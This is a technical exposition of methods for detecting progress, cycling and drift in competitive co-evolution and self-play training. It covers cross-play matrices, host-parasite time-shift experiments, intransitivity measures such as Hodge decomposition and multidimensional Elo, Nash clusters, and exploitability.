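Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced this kind of analysis in 1995, for simulated pursuers and evaders. Their CIAO plots ("current individual versus ancestral opponent") show how the best player of each generation scores against the best opponent of its own generation and of every earlier one. For example, the best pursuer of generation 5 plays the best evaders of generations 0 to 5. The shade of each cell gives the score, and the cells fill one triangle of the matrix. Cliff and Miller also drew idealised plots of what they expected to find, with a smooth gradient for continuous progress and diagonal bands for cycling.

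Nolfi and Floreano, in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, also played each champion against opponents from later generations. They call this a master tournament, and it covers every pairing of predator and prey generations. Their predator was a small wheeled robot with a camera. The prey could drive twice as fast but had only short-range sensors, and the predator won if it touched the prey within 500 time steps. Two populations of 100 evolved in simulation for 100 generations, and they ran the experiment ten times.

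On average over the ten runs, neither side got better against the full set of opponents. In the best run, predators won about as often against newer prey as against older prey. Nolfi and Floreano watched the robots and established that both sides were cycling between strategies. Predators either chased the prey or waited for it to come close, and prey either kept still near a wall or drove around fast. Chasing catches prey that keeps still but not fast prey, while waiting catches only fast prey. In the best run, the prey took up fast driving in generation 21, abandoned it 15 generations later, and returned to it in generations 58 and 98.

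The matrix from that run has no regular diagonal bands. Most of the variation is between prey of different generations, because sudden switches by the prey drove the cycle. Some of the scatter is due to chance, since each cell is a single game from a random starting orientation.

### What a tartan plot means

Real plots rarely match the idealised ones. Cartlidge and Bullock examined 22 published plots. Ten were "tartan", meaning an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles, 8 showed progress, and 4 were nearly uniform and showed no progress. None had regular bands. Some researchers had taken tartan patterns as evidence of cycling.

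To test that reading, Cartlidge and Bullock made plots for rock-paper-scissors populations whose strategies they could inspect directly. They began with the players described earlier, whose strategies cycled regularly. The raw plot had faint diagonal bands, which became clear after the researchers blurred the image and traced its contours.

They then replaced each player's fixed probabilities with a small program that chose each move based on the opponent's previous moves. A mutation in such a program tends either to have no effect or to change its play abruptly. The populations still cycled, but irregularly, and the plot showed a tartan pattern. The best player in population A switched to playing mostly paper eight times, and in six of those cases the best player in population B had already moved to rock.

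Finally, they let the same programs reproduce at random, regardless of score. The plot again showed a tartan pattern, even though without selection the populations could only drift and any return to an old strategy was a coincidence.

A tartan plot can therefore result from either irregular cycling or random drift. Cartlidge and Bullock showed one representative run of each and did not measure how the plots differed, so a suitable statistic might still distinguish them. After image processing, the irregular cycle's plot had one diagonal band that the drift plot lacked, but they suspected it might be an artefact of the plot's edge.

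They also argue that cycles should normally be irregular. A cycle keeps a fixed period only if each side takes about the same time to find every counter-strategy, and in a complex game the search may take much longer in one cycle than in the next. In their irregular run, one population was stuck on rock against paper from generation 23 until it found scissors in generation 37. During such a stretch the loop is disengaged, and the strategies drift until a better one appears. A simulation of three competing strains of *E. coli* did produce fairly regular bands, probably because all three strains were always present and none had to be rediscovered.

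Researchers can tell cycling from drift by recording what the agents do as well as who wins. In the cycling populations, a change on one side usually brought a predictable response from the other, whereas in the drifting populations, one side's behaviour didn't help predict the other's. Behaviour is easy to record in rock-paper-scissors because there are only three moves. For more complex agents, researchers have to choose which behaviours to track, as Nolfi and Floreano did when they plotted each robot's average speed and its distance from its opponent.

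### Cheaper and fuller versions

The number of pairings in a full matrix grows with the square of the number of checkpoints. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, evolved simulated creatures made of blocks, which competed to get close to a cube. A full matrix for 500 generations would have needed 250,000 pairings, so they used only the champion of every tenth generation, which reduced the number to 2,500. This loses short-term detail, but they argue that most of it is irrelevant and that the long-term patterns are easier to see without it.

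Regular sampling can hide a cycle completely. If an evaluator keeps every third checkpoint from the loop between Ann and Bob, Ann plays rock and Bob plays scissors in all of them. Every cell is 100%, and the loop appears not to have changed. Adding a short run of consecutive checkpoints to the sample guards against this and takes little extra compute.

Miconi and Channon's matrix showed that, in one run, population 2 had a champion around generation 110 that could beat every opponent sampled from population 1 over the whole run. By about generation 120, population 2 had replaced it with a creature that scored even better against the current opponent but lost to the next ones. Miconi and Channon attribute this to over-specialisation. In other cases, a new type of opponent appeared, and a generally weak creature became champion because it lost to that opponent less badly than the others did.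 The matrix also showed when a population had settled on one type of creature, because the champions from then on had nearly identical records.

Stanley and Miikkulainen (2011), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, monitored evolving robot duellists with a different shortcut, the dominance tournament. The first generation's champion is the first dominant strategy. Each later champion becomes dominant only if it beats every previous dominant strategy. With two populations, it has to beat every dominant strategy on the other side. Champions play only against dominant strategies, which keeps the number of games low, but the result is only a list of the generations in which new dominant strategies appeared.

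A growing list is good evidence of historical progress, because no strategy on it loses to an earlier one on the list. A list that stops growing is harder to interpret, because the loop may be cycling or may have stopped changing. If one population cycles from rock to paper to scissors, for example, rock and paper join the list, but scissors doesn't because it loses to rock, and nothing joins after that. The latest dominant strategy also isn't necessarily the strongest, since in this example it is paper, which loses to scissors. Miconi and Channon point out more generally that earlier players may still beat the current dominant strategy, and they doubt that the list captures the course of a run precisely.

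Bader-Natal and Pollack go in the opposite direction and add information. They object that plots of champions depend on how the researcher defines the best player and reveal little about the rest of the population. In their tables, a cell is the average result of all the players in one generation against all the opponents in another. This is much more expensive:

| Method | Pairings for a run of 500 generations |
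|---|---|
| CIAO plot for one side | 125,250 |
| Master tournament | 250,000 |
| Master tournament, every tenth generation | 2,500 |
| Whole populations of 20 | 100,000,000 |
| Whole populations of 20, every tenth generation | 1,000,000 |

To summarise such a table, Nolfi and Floreano averaged each champion's results against all generations. Bader-Natal and Pollack point out that this average hides cycling, as in Ann's matrix, where every row averages 50. They instead compare how the newest population and the oldest one in memory perform against all the opponents in memory. On simple test games, this method distinguished arms races from cycling, disengagement and other failures. The result can change with the number of generations in memory, so a run needs checking with more than one setting.

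### Hosts against past and future parasites

Biologists have the same measurement problem with hosts and parasites, and they can run the same tournament if both species survive freezing. In a *time-shift experiment*, they revive hosts from one date and expose them to parasites from earlier, the same and later dates. The usual subjects are bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them. Biologists use these experiments to distinguish arms races, which correspond to escalation, from *fluctuating selection*, which corresponds to cycling. In an arms race, resistance and infectivity keep broadening. Under fluctuating selection, parasites specialise on whichever hosts are common, which gives rare hosts an advantage.

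Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*, worked out what each should look like. In an arms race, a given host is more vulnerable the further into the future its parasites come from. Under fluctuating selection, its vulnerability rises and falls in a wave. Their model has one gene with two variants in each species, and the frequencies of the variants swing up and down with the same period. The average infection rate is then

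infection rate = 1/2 + a × b × cos(2π × (lag − shift) / period)

where a and b are the sizes of the host's and the parasite's swings, the lag is how far the parasite trails the host, and the shift is how much later the parasite sample is than the host sample. Suppose both frequencies swing all the way between 0 and 1, so that a and b are each 1/2, with a period of 12 rounds and a lag of 2.

| Shift in rounds | −4 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +4 | +6 | +8 |
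|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection rate | 25% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 75% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 25% |

A researcher who tested only the shifts from −4 to +2 would see a steady rise and might report an arms race. Gandon and colleagues warn that arms races and cycles look alike over short time shifts. In this model, a rise can last for half a cycle before it reverses, so the shifts have to cover well over half a cycle. Pooling neighbouring samples also weakens the wave. Pooling each side's samples over half a cycle shrinks it to about 40% of its size, and pooling over a full cycle removes it.

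Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2024) ran a large tournament of this kind in *Phage-driven coevolution reveals trade-off between antibiotic and phage resistance in Salmonella anatum*. They grew *Salmonella* with a phage for 60 days, moving 1% of the culture to fresh broth every two days, for 30 transfers. From every second transfer they kept ten bacteria and ten phages, 150 of each in total. They then tested all 22,500 pairings by putting a drop of phage on a layer of bacteria and checking whether it cleared a spot. Each cell of their matrix is the share of 100 pairings that led to infection.

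The results indicated an arms race in transfers 2 to 10 and fluctuating selection in transfers 12 to 30. Zhao and colleagues' time-shift comparisons span only two transfers in each direction, which is short by the standard of Gandon and colleagues, so the early phase could be the rising part of a slow cycle. Genetic evidence gives some support for a change from an arms race to fluctuating selection. Evolved bacteria had mutations in the gene for a surface protein that the phage uses to attach, and these mutations were more frequent in the arms-race phase. Deleting the gene made the bacteria less competitive, so resistance had a disadvantage that could have stopped the arms race.

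Other experiments have shown the same change. According to *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, short experiments often show arms races, and longer ones can shift to fluctuating selection as resistance reduces the bacteria's fitness more. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* describes a similar shift in another bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Some of those populations contained phages that could infect every host, so a lack of the necessary mutations doesn't explain why the arms race stalled. Trained agents may not face a comparable trade-off, but these results are a reason not to extrapolate from an early gradient in a cross-play matrix.

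Whether opponents escalate or cycle also depends on how often they meet. Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015), in *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, grew the same bacterium and phage under different conditions. In soil that they left alone or stirred once a day, bacteria from day 9 resisted phages from that day better than earlier or later ones, which indicates fluctuating selection. In soil and water that they shook continually, resistance and infectivity both rose over time, as in an arms race. Adding nutrients to the soil didn't have this effect. Changing how a training loop chooses opponents might similarly affect whether it cycles or escalates.

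A cycle in the results doesn't prove that the same underlying strategies have returned. The Molecular Ecologist's *It takes all the sequencing you can do, just to keep up* describes a study of a roundworm and a bacterium over 23 worm generations. Bacteria from the worms' own time harmed them more than bacteria from the past or future, which is the pattern of fluctuating selection. Yet genome sequencing found no worm genes that selection had pushed one way and then back. The bacteria did show a reversal, first gaining and then losing copies of a piece of DNA that carries a toxin gene.

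### Why a perfect matrix proves only historical progress

Every opponent in a cross-play matrix comes from the same run. Miconi and Channon compare judging an agent against these opponents to confusing a training set with a test set. They took two runs, each with two populations, and had the sampled champions of each population play all 150 sampled champions of the other three populations. Two champions from population 2 of the first run, from around generations 340 and 360, beat nearly all their opponents. Both had perfect records within their own run, but several other champions of the same population also had perfect records there and did much worse against outsiders. One population in the second run had three champions with perfect records within that run, yet it did worse overall than a population in the first run that had none.

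Training against old champions makes the matrix look better without necessarily making the agents better. Nolfi and Floreano repeated their robot experiment with a *hall of fame*, drawing each robot's ten opponents at random from all previous generations instead of from the last ten. The matrix came close to the ideal gradient. They then matched the best robots from ten hall-of-fame runs against the best from ten standard runs. The hall-of-fame robots tended to be more general, but their advantage was smaller than expected from the matrices.

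When Nolfi and Floreano also gave the prey a camera, the result reversed. The hall-of-fame runs again showed the larger rise in their own master tournaments, but their robots tended to lose to robots from the standard runs. This shows that the matrices can rank two training methods in the wrong order, but results varied too much between runs to be evidence that a hall of fame usually hurts. Nolfi and Floreano attribute the losses to the effect that Miconi calls ossification.

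*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* tests predator and prey robots from independent runs on a larger scale. It compares four training methods, with ten runs of 75 billion simulated steps per method. Three methods draw opponents from an archive. The fourth, Generalist, has no archive and keeps 80 agents on each side. It trains copies of some agents against ten opponents, then tests them against all 80. A copy survives only if it outperforms an existing agent in that wider test, so improvements that work only against the training opponents tend to disappear.

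All four methods produced historical progress overall. With Generalist, the final robots did steadily better against older opponents over all ten phases of training, but with the plain archive (a hall of fame), they did so only over the last four. The study then selected a champion predator and a champion prey from each of the 40 runs and had every predator chase every prey, so 39 of each robot's 40 opponents came from other runs. A predator scores between 0 and 1, with more for a faster catch, and the prey scores one minus that.

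| Training method | Average predator score | Average prey score |
|---|---|---|
| Archive of all past champions | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Archive with a size limit, minus weak opponents | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive that ten populations share | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

Scores varied widely between pairings, with standard deviations near 0.4, but Generalist's lead over each of the other methods was statistically significant for both predators and prey. Its two best predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey champions from the other methods.

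This is much stronger evidence of global progress than a gradient within one run. But all 40 runs used the same robots, arena and kind of neural network, so their champions may share weaknesses that no match among them would reveal. Individual champions also had obvious gaps. One Generalist predator was effective against most prey but spun harmlessly on the spot when a particular opponent moved back and forth.

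Nolfi and Floreano looked for such gaps by freezing their best robots and evolving new opponents from scratch against each one. In all the set-ups described above, including the one with cameras where the matrix had shown clear progress, the new opponents reached optimal or nearly optimal performance within 100 generations. The exception was a later set-up with light sensors and 13 obstacles, where the new predators caught the frozen prey less than 15% of the time in 8 of 10 attempts. New prey still learned to escape the frozen predators in that set-up.

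## How much of the competition runs in circles?

The tartan plots showed how easily people misread a cross-play matrix by eye. Several measures instead quantify how nontransitive the results are. They can give different results for the same matrix because they use different definitions of a cycle.

### Counting three-way cycles

The oldest measure, which Kendall and Smith proposed in 1940, is the number of groups of three agents that form a cycle. Twenty checkpoints make 1,140 groups of three. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) count these cycles by matrix multiplication. They write 1 in the table wherever the row's agent beats the column's agent and 0 everywhere else, then cube the matrix. Each diagonal entry of the result is the number of three-way cycles that include the corresponding agent. Finding the longest cycle is much harder, and no known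 method does it quickly for every large table.

A cycle in which each agent beats the next in 51% of games counts as much as rock-paper-scissors. Counting three-agent cycles is also useless for loops with two roles, because the shortest cycle there needs two attackers and two defenders.

### Splitting the results into ratings and cycles

The Hodge decomposition, which Balduzzi and colleagues apply to tournaments, takes the size of each win into account. Like Nash averaging, it works on log-odds, where 0 means a win rate of 50% and 1 means 73%. If one rating per agent explains all the results, A's log-odds of beating B plus B's log-odds of beating C equal A's log-odds of beating C.

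Suppose A's log-odds are 1 over B and 0.5 over C, and B's are 1 over C. An agent's rating is its average log-odds against the whole pool, counting itself as 0. A's rating is (0 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5, B's is (−1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0, and C's is (−0.5 − 1 + 0) / 3 = −0.5. Subtracting the rating differences from the actual log-odds leaves a remainder:

| Pairing | Win rate | Log-odds | Rating difference | Remainder |
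|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 73% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A over C | 62% | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

A remainder of −0.5 for A over C is the same as 0.5 for C over A, so the remainders form a cycle of strength 0.5, from A to B to C and back to A. The squared log-odds total 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25. The ratings account for 1.5 of this and the cycle for 0.75, so the cyclic share is one third. The two parts always sum to the total when every pair carries equal weight. With more agents, the remainder is a sum of many three-way cycles.

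For attackers and defenders, the same method subtracts each attacker's average and each defender's average. In the earlier example, the tenth attacker gained 400 Elo points against the first defender and the tenth defender gained 200 against the first attacker, but the two newest models were level. The remainder is 50 points in each of the four cells, which is 5% of the squared variation, so one rating per model describes that table fairly well.

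*The Network HHD* (Strang, Abbott and Thomas, 2020) shows that when competitors' traits vary at random, the expected size of the cyclic part depends on how strongly an agent's success against one opponent correlates with its success against another. When the correlation is strong, the results are mostly transitive. The cyclic part should therefore be small in a loop that builds general skill and large in one that produces specialised counters.

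A win rate of 100% has infinite log-odds, so evaluators have to cap it, and their choice of cap affects the cyclic share. The schedule also matters, because Elo ratings depend on who plays whom once transitivity fails, as Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*. A full cross-play matrix with equal numbers of games avoids an uneven schedule, though the choice of checkpoints still affects the result.

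### Giving each agent more than one number

Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues also propose, predicts results from the ratings and the cycles together. In its simplest form, each agent has a rating and a position on a flat map, with coordinates x and y:

log-odds of A over B = (A's rating − B's rating) + (A's x × B's y − A's y × B's x)

The map term is positive if B lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from A, as seen from the centre, so three agents spaced evenly around the centre beat each other in a circle. In the worked example, placing A, B and C a third of a turn apart, each 0.76 from the centre, adds the missing 0.5 to each link. More complicated cycles need more pairs of coordinates.

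Balduzzi and colleagues tried this on published results for seven versions of AlphaGo and an older Go program, Zen. Three of the eight formed a cycle: Zen, a version of AlphaGo with a value network (which estimates who is winning), and a version with a policy network (which suggests moves).

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network over policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
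| Policy network over Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen over value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong winner in two of the three pairings, while multidimensional Elo predicts all three correctly. But multidimensional Elo uses three numbers per program instead of one, so it should fit a table of eight programs more closely.

Predicting new games is a harder test. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) compared rating systems on eight datasets, including chess, Go, tennis and people's votes between language models. A statistical test rejected Elo's model on all eight, yet ordinary Elo predicted the next result better than multidimensional Elo on five. Multidimensional Elo beat all three single-rating systems only on the card game Hearthstone. That dataset had 27 players with about 4,600 games each, while most of the others had thousands of players with 40 to 200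 games each. Tang and colleagues conclude that when there are few games per player, the estimation error from the extra parameters outweighs the gain in realism. The language models had about 23,000 comparisons each, and the systems predicted those votes almost equally well, so any cycles among those models probably mattered little.

### Transitive but not additive

In the worked example, A beats both B and C, and B beats C. These results contain no cycle, yet the decomposition counts a third of them as cyclic. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) object to this way of measuring in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. Results are transitive if they put the agents in a consistent order. Additivity is a much stronger condition, which also requires the log-odds of A beating C to equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. The decomposition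 counts every departure from additivity as cyclic, even when the results are transitive.

In their three-player example, the first player beats each of the others 55% of the time, and the second beats the third 95% of the time. Elo ranks the second player above the first because the second scores more points in total, even though the first is favored against both of the others. The cyclic share is 33%.

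Bertrand and colleagues propose describing each player by a strength and a consistency:

log-odds of A over B = A's consistency × B's consistency × (A's strength − B's strength)

A consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. The formula fits the worked example exactly if A, B and C have strengths of 0.25, 0 and −0.25 and consistencies of 1, 4 and 1. B's more predictable results can therefore explain the example without a cycle. The formula covers only transitive results, but the full method can add cyclic components. On a wide range of games, the method predicted hidden match-ups better on average than multidimensional Elo, while using fewer numbers per player.

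For three agents, simple algebra shows that a cyclic share of one third or less rules out a cycle, a share above two thirds proves there is one, and a share in between can occur with or without one. Larger tables have no such simple rule, so the cyclic share is best read alongside a count of cycles.

Bertrand and colleagues also fitted their model to games between strong chess players on the website Lichess. When they kept only pairs who had played each other more than 80 times, the main component of the results was fully transitive. StarCraft II results were less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games. The chess result suggests that some apparent cycles are noise, although the stricter cut-off also changed which players were in the sample.

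### False cycles among near-equal agents

If all the checkpoints in a table are equally strong, every match is a coin toss. Any group of three then forms a cycle in two of its eight possible outcomes, so 20 equal checkpoints show about 285 three-way cycles. Longer matches don't reduce this number, because nearly every match still has a winner, even if the margin is narrow. Noise alone also produces an average cyclic share of about (K − 2) / K among K equal checkpoints, which is one third for 3 checkpoints and 90% for 20. Playing more games reduces the absolute size of the cyclic part, but not its share.

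Slow progress produces false cycles too. If each checkpoint is 20 Elo points stronger than the last and every pair plays 100 games without draws, about 13% of groups of three consecutive checkpoints will appear to form a cycle. With 1,000 games per pair, the figure falls to about 0.1%.

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, provide a better test than counting. Adapted to a training run, it goes like this:

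1. Fit one rating per checkpoint to all the results.
2. For each pairing, square the difference between the actual result and the predicted one. Multiply by the number of games, and add up the totals.
3. Simulate many tournaments with the same schedule, in which only the ratings and chance affect the results.
4. If the real total is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

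In one set of simulations, Singh and Davidov built two three-way cycles into a pool of 30 competitors, with 10 comparisons per pair. Their test detected the cycling 82% of the time, while the classical count of cycles detected it 8% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. These simulations used winning margins, which carry more information than wins and losses, so a test on win rates would need more games.

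The test can miss cycles that involve only a few of many checkpoints, so a suspicious stretch of the run is worth testing separately. It can't find anything if each checkpoint has played only its predecessor, because ratings can then fit the results perfectly. A significant result is evidence against additivity, but not necessarily of cycles. Singh and Davidov's test rejected the rating model in all nine seasons of American professional basketball they examined. They interpret this as cyclical structure, but differences in consistency between teams could produce the same result.

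*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) reports a cycle among three checkpoints of a Xiangqi (Chinese chess) program trained by self-play. Over at least 100 games per pair, the first checkpoint beat the second 62% of the time, the second beat the third 54% of the time, and the third beat the first 63% of the time. (The paper prints the last figure for the wrong pair, but no other reading gives a cycle.)

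At 100 games per pair and without draws, the three log-odds add up to 1.18 around the circle, more than three times their standard error of 0.35, which is good evidence against additivity. The cycle, however, depends on the second checkpoint's 54% score against the third, and two equal players would produce a score at least that high in about a quarter of 100-game matches. If the second checkpoint is actually slightly weaker than the third, the three can be ranked from strongest to weakest. Confirming a true win rate of 54% would take nearly 1,000 games. These should be new games, because researchers pick out such trios for looking like cycles.

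Judges can also create cycles. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* that pooled preferences can be cyclic even if every judge is consistent. If one judge ranks three models A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. More comparisons won't remove this kind of cycle.

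### Nash clusters and the spinning top

A single number for the whole table can't show whether cycles are more common among weak agents or strong ones. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) measure this with Nash clusters. They find the most even Nash equilibrium for the whole pool, as in Nash averaging, and put every agent with a positive weight into the first cluster. Then they remove those agents and repeat until no agents are left.

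An agent that beats all the others is in a cluster by itself. If the pool contains strong and weak versions of rock, paper and scissors, and every strong version beats every weak one, the agents form two clusters of three. The order of the clusters measures strength, and their size measures nontransitivity. Each cluster as a whole does at least as well as any later one, but individual members may lose to agents in later clusters.

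Cluster sizes depend on which agents are in the pool and on noise in the results. Identical copies of an agent share its weight and enlarge its cluster, so Czarnecki and colleagues removed duplicates first. Ma and colleagues, who use the agents in the equilibrium as a set of winners, show that errors in the results table carry over into the equilibrium.

Czarnecki and colleagues hypothesise that games people enjoy playing are shaped like a spinning top, with strength as the vertical axis and nontransitivity as the width. There are few ways to lose to everyone, so the bottom is narrow. At middling strength, many styles of play can counter each other. Near the top, few styles are still good enough, and results depend more on skill.

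They tested this on nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II. For most games, they created about 1,000 agents by varying the depth and random seed of search programs, some of which tried to lose. All nine games showed the expected shape, but some games invented for research did not. In Blotto, for example, where players divide a limited number of troops between battlefields, the clusters kept growing toward the top.

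### The evidence from human players

Sanjaya and colleagues looked for the same shape in human chess, using a collection of over a billion online games. They grouped players by rating and treated each group as one strategy. Three-way cycles and Nash clusters both peaked between ratings of 1300 and 1700 and declined on either side. Li and colleagues applied the method to more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi and found a similar peak in the middle.

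Neither result is a strong test of the hypothesis. When two bins had no games against each other, both papers filled the gap with Elo's prediction, which is always transitive. Gaps are most likely at the extremes, where there are few players, so the method helps produce the narrow ends.

Sampling error may help to produce the wide middle of the spinning top. Most of the chess data lies between ratings of 1300 and 1700, where neighbouring bins are nearly equal in strength. If two bins are 10 points apart, the stronger should score 51.4%, but over 1,000 games without draws that score has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. False cycles are therefore likely in the range where the papers found the most cycles. Real cycles should be hard to see, because each bin averages over many players with different styles. Running the same analysis on games simulated from the ratings alone would show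 how much of the shape is an artefact. For now, the artificial agents provide better evidence for the spinning top.

### A loop that passes through the middle

If the hypothesis is right, a loop that starts from weak play has to pass through the widest part of the top. Cycling should be most common there and become rarer as the agents improve. A loop that starts by imitating skilled humans, or whose agents search ahead, may begin above that part.

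Czarnecki and colleagues simulated how populations of different sizes improve, starting each one with the weakest agents in the pool. At every step, the weakest agent that could beat the population on average replaced the oldest member. Small populations got stuck in cycles. Larger ones got stuck at a higher level, and above a critical size almost all of them reached the strongest agents. Sanjaya and colleagues repeated this with their chess table, where populations of 50 or more succeeded.

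A related theorem explains why a larger population helps. If the population contains an entire Nash cluster, any new agent that beats every member must belong to a stronger cluster. This isn't guaranteed if the population contains only part of the cluster. The theorem is consistent with the Core War results of Kumar and colleagues, where cycles fell by 77% when new programs had to face more of their predecessors.

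Cycling at middling strength is therefore weak evidence that a loop has reached its limit. Adding old opponents to the training pool could help the loop improve again without a new algorithm or a larger model. A cyclic part that shrinks late in the run would fit the hypothesis, but only if it shrinks in absolute size and the checkpoints still differ.

The prediction also assumes that the game has fewer counter-strategies at the highest levels of skill. Attacks on language models may be more like Blotto, which has more counter-strategies at higher levels, and in that case cycling would increase as the loop got stronger.

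### Cycles in the game and cycles in the run

Almost every complex game contains cycles, but a training run may never follow them. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, each player uses its early moves to encode an identification number in stones on its own half of the board. Both players then look up the two numbers in a table that lists the winner of each pairing, and the loser resigns. No sensible training process would produce such players, so this cycle is no reason to expect a Go program to cycle during training.

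A run can avoid cycles even when the game is entirely cyclic, as rock-paper-scissors is. The toy loop that converged on the equal mixture has 50% in every cell of its matrix, so the cyclic part is zero.

A game can have cycles even if the table of results shows none. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) note in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that an agent that seems worse than another may be part of a cycle that nobody has fully observed. For example, in a pool with only rock and paper, paper looks like an improvement because there is no scissors to beat it.

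The cycle count, the cyclic share and the Nash clusters all ignore the order of the checkpoints, so they can't show whether the run itself followed a cycle. An evaluator can test for that by looking at groups of three checkpoints from nearby points in training. If the run went around in a circle, each checkpoint in a group should beat the one before it, but the newest should lose to the oldest. Noise among equal agents produces this pattern and its reverse equally often, so a clear excess in one direction is evidence of real cycling. Each group has to span less than one lap of the cycle, because checkpoints from different laps can show the reverse pattern.

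## How easily can the current agent still be beaten?

Exploitability measures how an agent would do against the most damaging opponent it could face, even if nobody has trained that opponent. It can therefore reveal a weakness that every checkpoint in a run shares, which ratings, cross-play matrices and cycle counts can miss because they depend on opponents that already exist. It also detects improvement when every match stays at 50%, as in the toy loop that converged.

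### Exploitability and NashConv

A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The *value* of a game is a player's average score when both sides play perfectly, which is 0 in rock-paper-scissors. An agent's exploitability is how far a best response's average score against it exceeds that value.

| Strategy | Best response | Result for the best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Paper | Wins every game | 1 |
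| 50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors | Paper | Wins 50%, draws 25%, loses 25% | 0.25 |
| A third of each | Any move | Wins, draws and loses equally often | 0 |

*NashConv* is the sum of both players' exploitability. If Ann always plays rock and Bob plays the 50/25/25 mixture, their NashConv is 1.25. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) divide the sum by the number of players, which gives 0.625 here, and call the result the exploitability of the pair. Both measures are zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

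Adding the two sides together removes the need to know the game's value. In a zero-sum game, the value to one side is the negative of the value to the other, so the two cancel:

NashConv = best response's winnings against Ann + best response's winnings against Bob

This helps with attackers and defenders, because nobody knows how often a perfect attacker would succeed against a perfect defender. Suppose the training log shows only that the current attacker succeeds against the current defender 40% of the time. Suppose also that the best possible attacker would succeed against the current defender 70% of the time, and the best possible defender would hold the current attacker to 10%. NashConv is then 60 percentage points, and a perfect attacker would succeed against a perfect defender between 10% and 70% of the time.

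### The duality gap

Researchers who work on generative adversarial networks (GANs) use the same quantity under another name. In a GAN, a generator makes artificial images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Each network's score depends on the other, so the scores are as ambiguous as a win rate in self-play. The *duality gap* is

best discriminator's score against the current generator − current discriminator's score against the best generator

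*On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) notes that the gap is never negative and is zero at a Nash equilibrium. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

*A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* (2018) estimates the gap by freezing each network in turn and training a new opponent against it for a fixed number of steps. The new opponents start as copies of the current ones to save compute, and each phase uses separate data to avoid biasing the estimate. The paper recommends the gap for detecting mode collapse, where a generator produces only a few kinds of image. Starting from copies may limit the search to strategies close to those the loop has already tried.

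### The current agent and the average agent

A loop's current agent can be easy to beat even when its average agent is unbeatable. Suppose a player cycles through rock, paper and scissors, playing one move per round. The average agent picks one of the player's checkpoints at random before each game.

| Round | Current strategy | Exploitability of the current agent | Mixture the average agent plays (rock/paper/scissors) | Exploitability of the average agent |
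|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1 | 100/0/0 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1 | 50/50/0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Scissors | 1 | 33/33/33 | 0 |
| 4 | Rock | 1 | 50/25/25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Paper | 1 | 40/40/20 | 0.2 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1 | 33/33/33 | 0 |

The current agent never improves, but the average agent's exploitability returns to zero every third round. In the other rounds, it is one divided by the number of rounds so far, so it is 0.01 after 100 rounds.

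Developers therefore need to measure the exploitability of the agent they plan to release. If they release only the newest checkpoint, it can be easy to exploit even when the average agent is not. Releasing the average agent means storing many checkpoints or training one network to imitate them all. It also works only if opponents can't tell which checkpoint they are facing, since anyone who recognises a checkpoint that always plays rock can beat it with paper.

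### Why ordinary learning can cycle forever

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, prove that this split between the current and average agents occurs in a large family of learning methods. In *regularized learning*, each player keeps a running total for every move of what that move would have earned so far. The player then chooses the mixture that maximises

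average of the running totals, weighted by the mixture − penalty for lopsided mixtures

The penalty, or regularizer, stops the player from putting everything on whichever move is currently ahead. Different penalties give different well-known algorithms.

The theorem concerns two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both players use every move, such as rock-paper-scissors. From almost any starting point, play returns as close as you like to where it began, infinitely often. This holds even if the two players use different penalties. The proof has three main steps:

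1. A certain measure of the players' combined distance from equilibrium never changes. Any increase on one side cancels a decrease on the other, because the game is zero-sum. Play therefore can't settle at the equilibrium unless it starts there.
2. If many copies of the game start from slightly different points, the region they occupy keeps the same volume as they move. This is because the payoff of each move depends only on the opponent's mixture and not on the player's own.
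3. By a theorem of Henri Poincaré's, motion that preserves volume and stays within bounds almost always comes back near its starting point.

*Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) treats the constant distance as the energy of a physical system. The players behave like a frictionless pendulum, which keeps swinging through its resting point.

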